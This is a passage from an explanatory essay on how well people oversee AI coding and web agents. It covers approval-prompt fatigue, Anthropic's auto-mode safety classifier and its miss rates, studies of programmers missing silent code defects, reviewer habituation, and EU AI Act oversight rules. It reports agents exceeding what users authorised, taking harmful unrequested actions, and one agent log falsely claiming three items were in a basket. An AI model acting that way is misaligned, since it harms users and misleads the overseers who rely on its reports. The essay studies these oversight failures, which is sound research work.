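Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring. Someone who approves every action can steer the agent by refusing, but someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it.

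The explanation is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a sign of good oversight. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how often the agent made a mistake and nobody interrupted it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed all along from those who gave up after ten.

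The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Watching for 45 minutes is long enough for the vigilance decrement to set in. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These stops work like announced failures, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

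### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, says that users accept 93% of approval prompts. An Anthropic article from August gives the figure as 97%. Neither article explains how the company calculated its figure, so the difference may not reflect a change in users' behaviour.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and a person who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't agree to everything, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

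Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped checking commands. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### Testers who approved a dangerous command

To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to plant a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it.

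Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier, because the two checks tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused only six of those. With both checks in place, 943 commands would have been stopped instead of 937.

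The testers had less reason to be careful than developers would, because they worked in a test environment where a deleted database would not have harmed their own projects. Developers protecting their own work might refuse more often. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate fatigue, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. And the company that ran the comparison was about to make the winning option its default.

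Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checked every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

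### How more prompts can reduce safety

Asking a person about more actions can make oversight worse, because people can examine only so many prompts properly. A simple model shows why. Let *K* be the number of prompts that a reviewer can examine in a day, *N* the number that appear, and *s* the share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt. Assume that the reviewer always recognises a dangerous action after examining it, but clicks through everything beyond the first *K* prompts' worth of effort, spread at random over the day. When *N* is larger than *K*, the share of dangerous actions caught is

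*s* × *K* / *N*

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and its reviewer can examine 40. If the agent requests approval for all 400, the reviewer examines a tenth of them and catches 10% of the dangerous ones. If the agent requests approval only for the 40 that look riskiest, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 80%.

Once the reviewer is at capacity, an extra prompt helps only if it is more likely than the average prompt to concern a dangerous action. Otherwise it takes attention away from a prompt that matters more.

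The model underestimates what a reviewer will catch, since some dangerous commands stand out at a glance. It also treats the reviewer's capacity as fixed, but a reviewer who gets tired, or learns that the prompts are nearly always harmless, will examine fewer than 40. The train drivers who worked a vigilance pedal while half asleep show how automatic a response can become when the same request recurs and the same answer always works.

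### Thirty-six programmers and code that passed its checks

Fewer prompts would not help an overseer who reads carefully but can't tell that the work is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Most rated their Python skill as intermediate.

In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two it wrote faulty code that failed a set of automatic checks and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two it wrote code with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements. Participants could read the code, change it, test it and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions.

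One silent defect was in a program that totaled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The table shows how far they got in each.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
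| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did more than the minimum in nearly all the tasks. They usually failed because they had not thought of the test that would expose the defect, and they usually did not realise they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

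Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates varied even more between defects than between skill levels, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to how often programmers miss defects in real work.

### A short-lived return to caution

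A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 38%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. They also found no overall difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one (39% and 40%). If the effect is real, though, it limits what planted failures can achieve, because an overseer might need one before almost every task.

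Telling people how they had done may work better. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were correct. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback, and they fixed 51% in the next round. They didn't check more often, but more of them recognised what their checks revealed. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement. One participant concluded from the results that the questions might contain a trap.

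### Gaze and activity as signs of oversight

The participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Across all the silent-defect tasks, those who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often. But 16 people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each of these people's two tasks, most of the differences in gaze disappeared and one reversed. Gaze therefore did not reliably indicate good oversight, and neither did heart or breathing measurements.

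Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether participants had recognised the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, partly because repairing a defect also takes time. When they fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

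This is a problem for any product that uses activity to judge whether someone is supervising. Watch Mode could detect whether a user had gone away, but a stricter version that required constant typing or clicking would have favoured the programmers who missed the defects.

### Web agents, code reviews and judgement calls

People also miss errors when they supervise agents that work on the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a system that displays its plan, its actions and browser screenshots. In the first study, people and agent together got the wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

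The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of its steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and a display that emphasised the process encouraged this reasoning. A list of the task's requirements worked best. The final version, which also set out the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that a clearer display is enough.

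Reviewers of agents' code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth.

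Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the code's quality. Better code would also deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, which suggests that reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But they could have become more lenient only with agents, or the agents' code could have improved.

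Some decisions have no single correct answer to check against. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the analysts can't just have been recognising the better option. They may have seen no reason to object to a reasonable suggestion. But an organisation that relies on its analysts' own judgement for such decisions would mostly be getting the agent's judgement instead.

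### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside this category.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to:

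- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

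The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 for the second. An organisation's duties in late 2026 therefore depend on whether that proposal is adopted.

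Neither article specifies a level of attention. They have no equivalent of the five-second limit on a driver's gaze or the ten seconds for a takeover, and they set no limit on how many decisions one person may supervise. The Act's closest rule requires two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A fixed limit would hardly suit both a loan system and an X-ray scanner, but without one, an organisation can appoint a trained person with full authority and give them 1,000 cases a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them at each decision.

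Sterz and colleagues offer a more demanding test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They argue that an overseer needs four things:

- **Causal power:** enough control over the system and its effects to change what happens.
- **Epistemic access:** a suitable understanding of the relevant parts of the situation.
- **Self-control:** the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out.
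- **Fitting intentions:** the aim of doing what the role requires.

An approval prompt supplies the first, since the person can always refuse. It may not supply the second if the person doesn't understand the command it shows. Fatigue weakens the third, and a deadline can undermine the fourth, because a developer who wants to finish has a reason to approve. The programmers who missed silent defects could change the code as they liked. Their main problem was a lack of epistemic access, even though the faulty code was on their screens.

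### Whether to check less often

Mitchell and colleagues are pessimistic about human oversight of agents. They argue that it is already failing and that using agents makes it worse, because agents produce more material than anyone can follow and people who delegate their work lose the skills they need to judge it. They also warn that if companies train agents on users' responses, careless approvals may reinforce the agents' mistakes. Their evidence for the loss of skills comes largely from other uses of AI and automation, and they describe some of it as early. They still want people to oversee agents, but they want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills up.

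People who favour fewer checks cite much of the same evidence. If people refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands when an agent asks about everything, constant prompts offer little protection and use up attention that could go elsewhere. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Dissanayake and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also reject constant vigilance and suggest telling overseers which requirements the automatic tests have not covered.

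The two sides disagree mainly about why overseers fail. Prompting overseers less often should help if the cause is too many prompts, but it will make little difference if they can't recognise a mistake even when they look for one. The experiment with 36 programmers supports the second explanation, at least for finished code. Participants had only six tasks and no stream of approval prompts, but still left 61% of the silent defects in place.

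The timing of checks may matter more than their frequency. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user can quickly settle that question without any special skill, so it is a good point at which to prompt them. The paid testers caught almost none of the commands that the classifier allowed, but they were not working on their own projects, so they had no intentions to compare the commands with.

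Checking whether a large program is correct takes time, skill and tests designed for the purpose, and an approval button in the middle of the work provides none of them.

### Where the comparison with driving holds

Overseers of software agents, like drivers, do much better when something alerts them to a problem. They also become less vigilant after a run of successes. Many of the programmers looked at faulty code and expected it to work, much as the high-trust Volvo drivers expected the car to brake.

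The greatest difference from driving is that an agent can usually stop before a risky command and stay stopped until morning, whereas a car at motorway speed can't wait for its driver. An agent that stops before it does harm can therefore have a very long neglect time. Many of its actions are also reversible. Programmers can undo a bad edit, for example, because they keep earlier versions of their code. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate relies on an AI model's classification, and even a small share of a very large number of actions can do a lot of harm.

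These advantages help only if someone discovers the mistake. A driver who looks up can usually see a stationary lorry, but an overseer may not notice that a program ignores refunds, because it runs normally and produces a plausible total. Nobody then has a reason to pause it or restore the old version, and the error may spread into invoices and accounts for months. For such errors, whether anyone runs a test that would reveal them matters more than how long the overseer looked away.

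Supervision of software is easier to measure than supervision of cars, however, because planting failures is safer. Developers can test an automatic safeguard on thousands of planted failures within hours, which gives them a far better chance of estimating *a*, the share of dangerous failures that the system announces. For the estimate to be accurate, the planted failures must resemble real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, about a third of its miss rate on the 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions.
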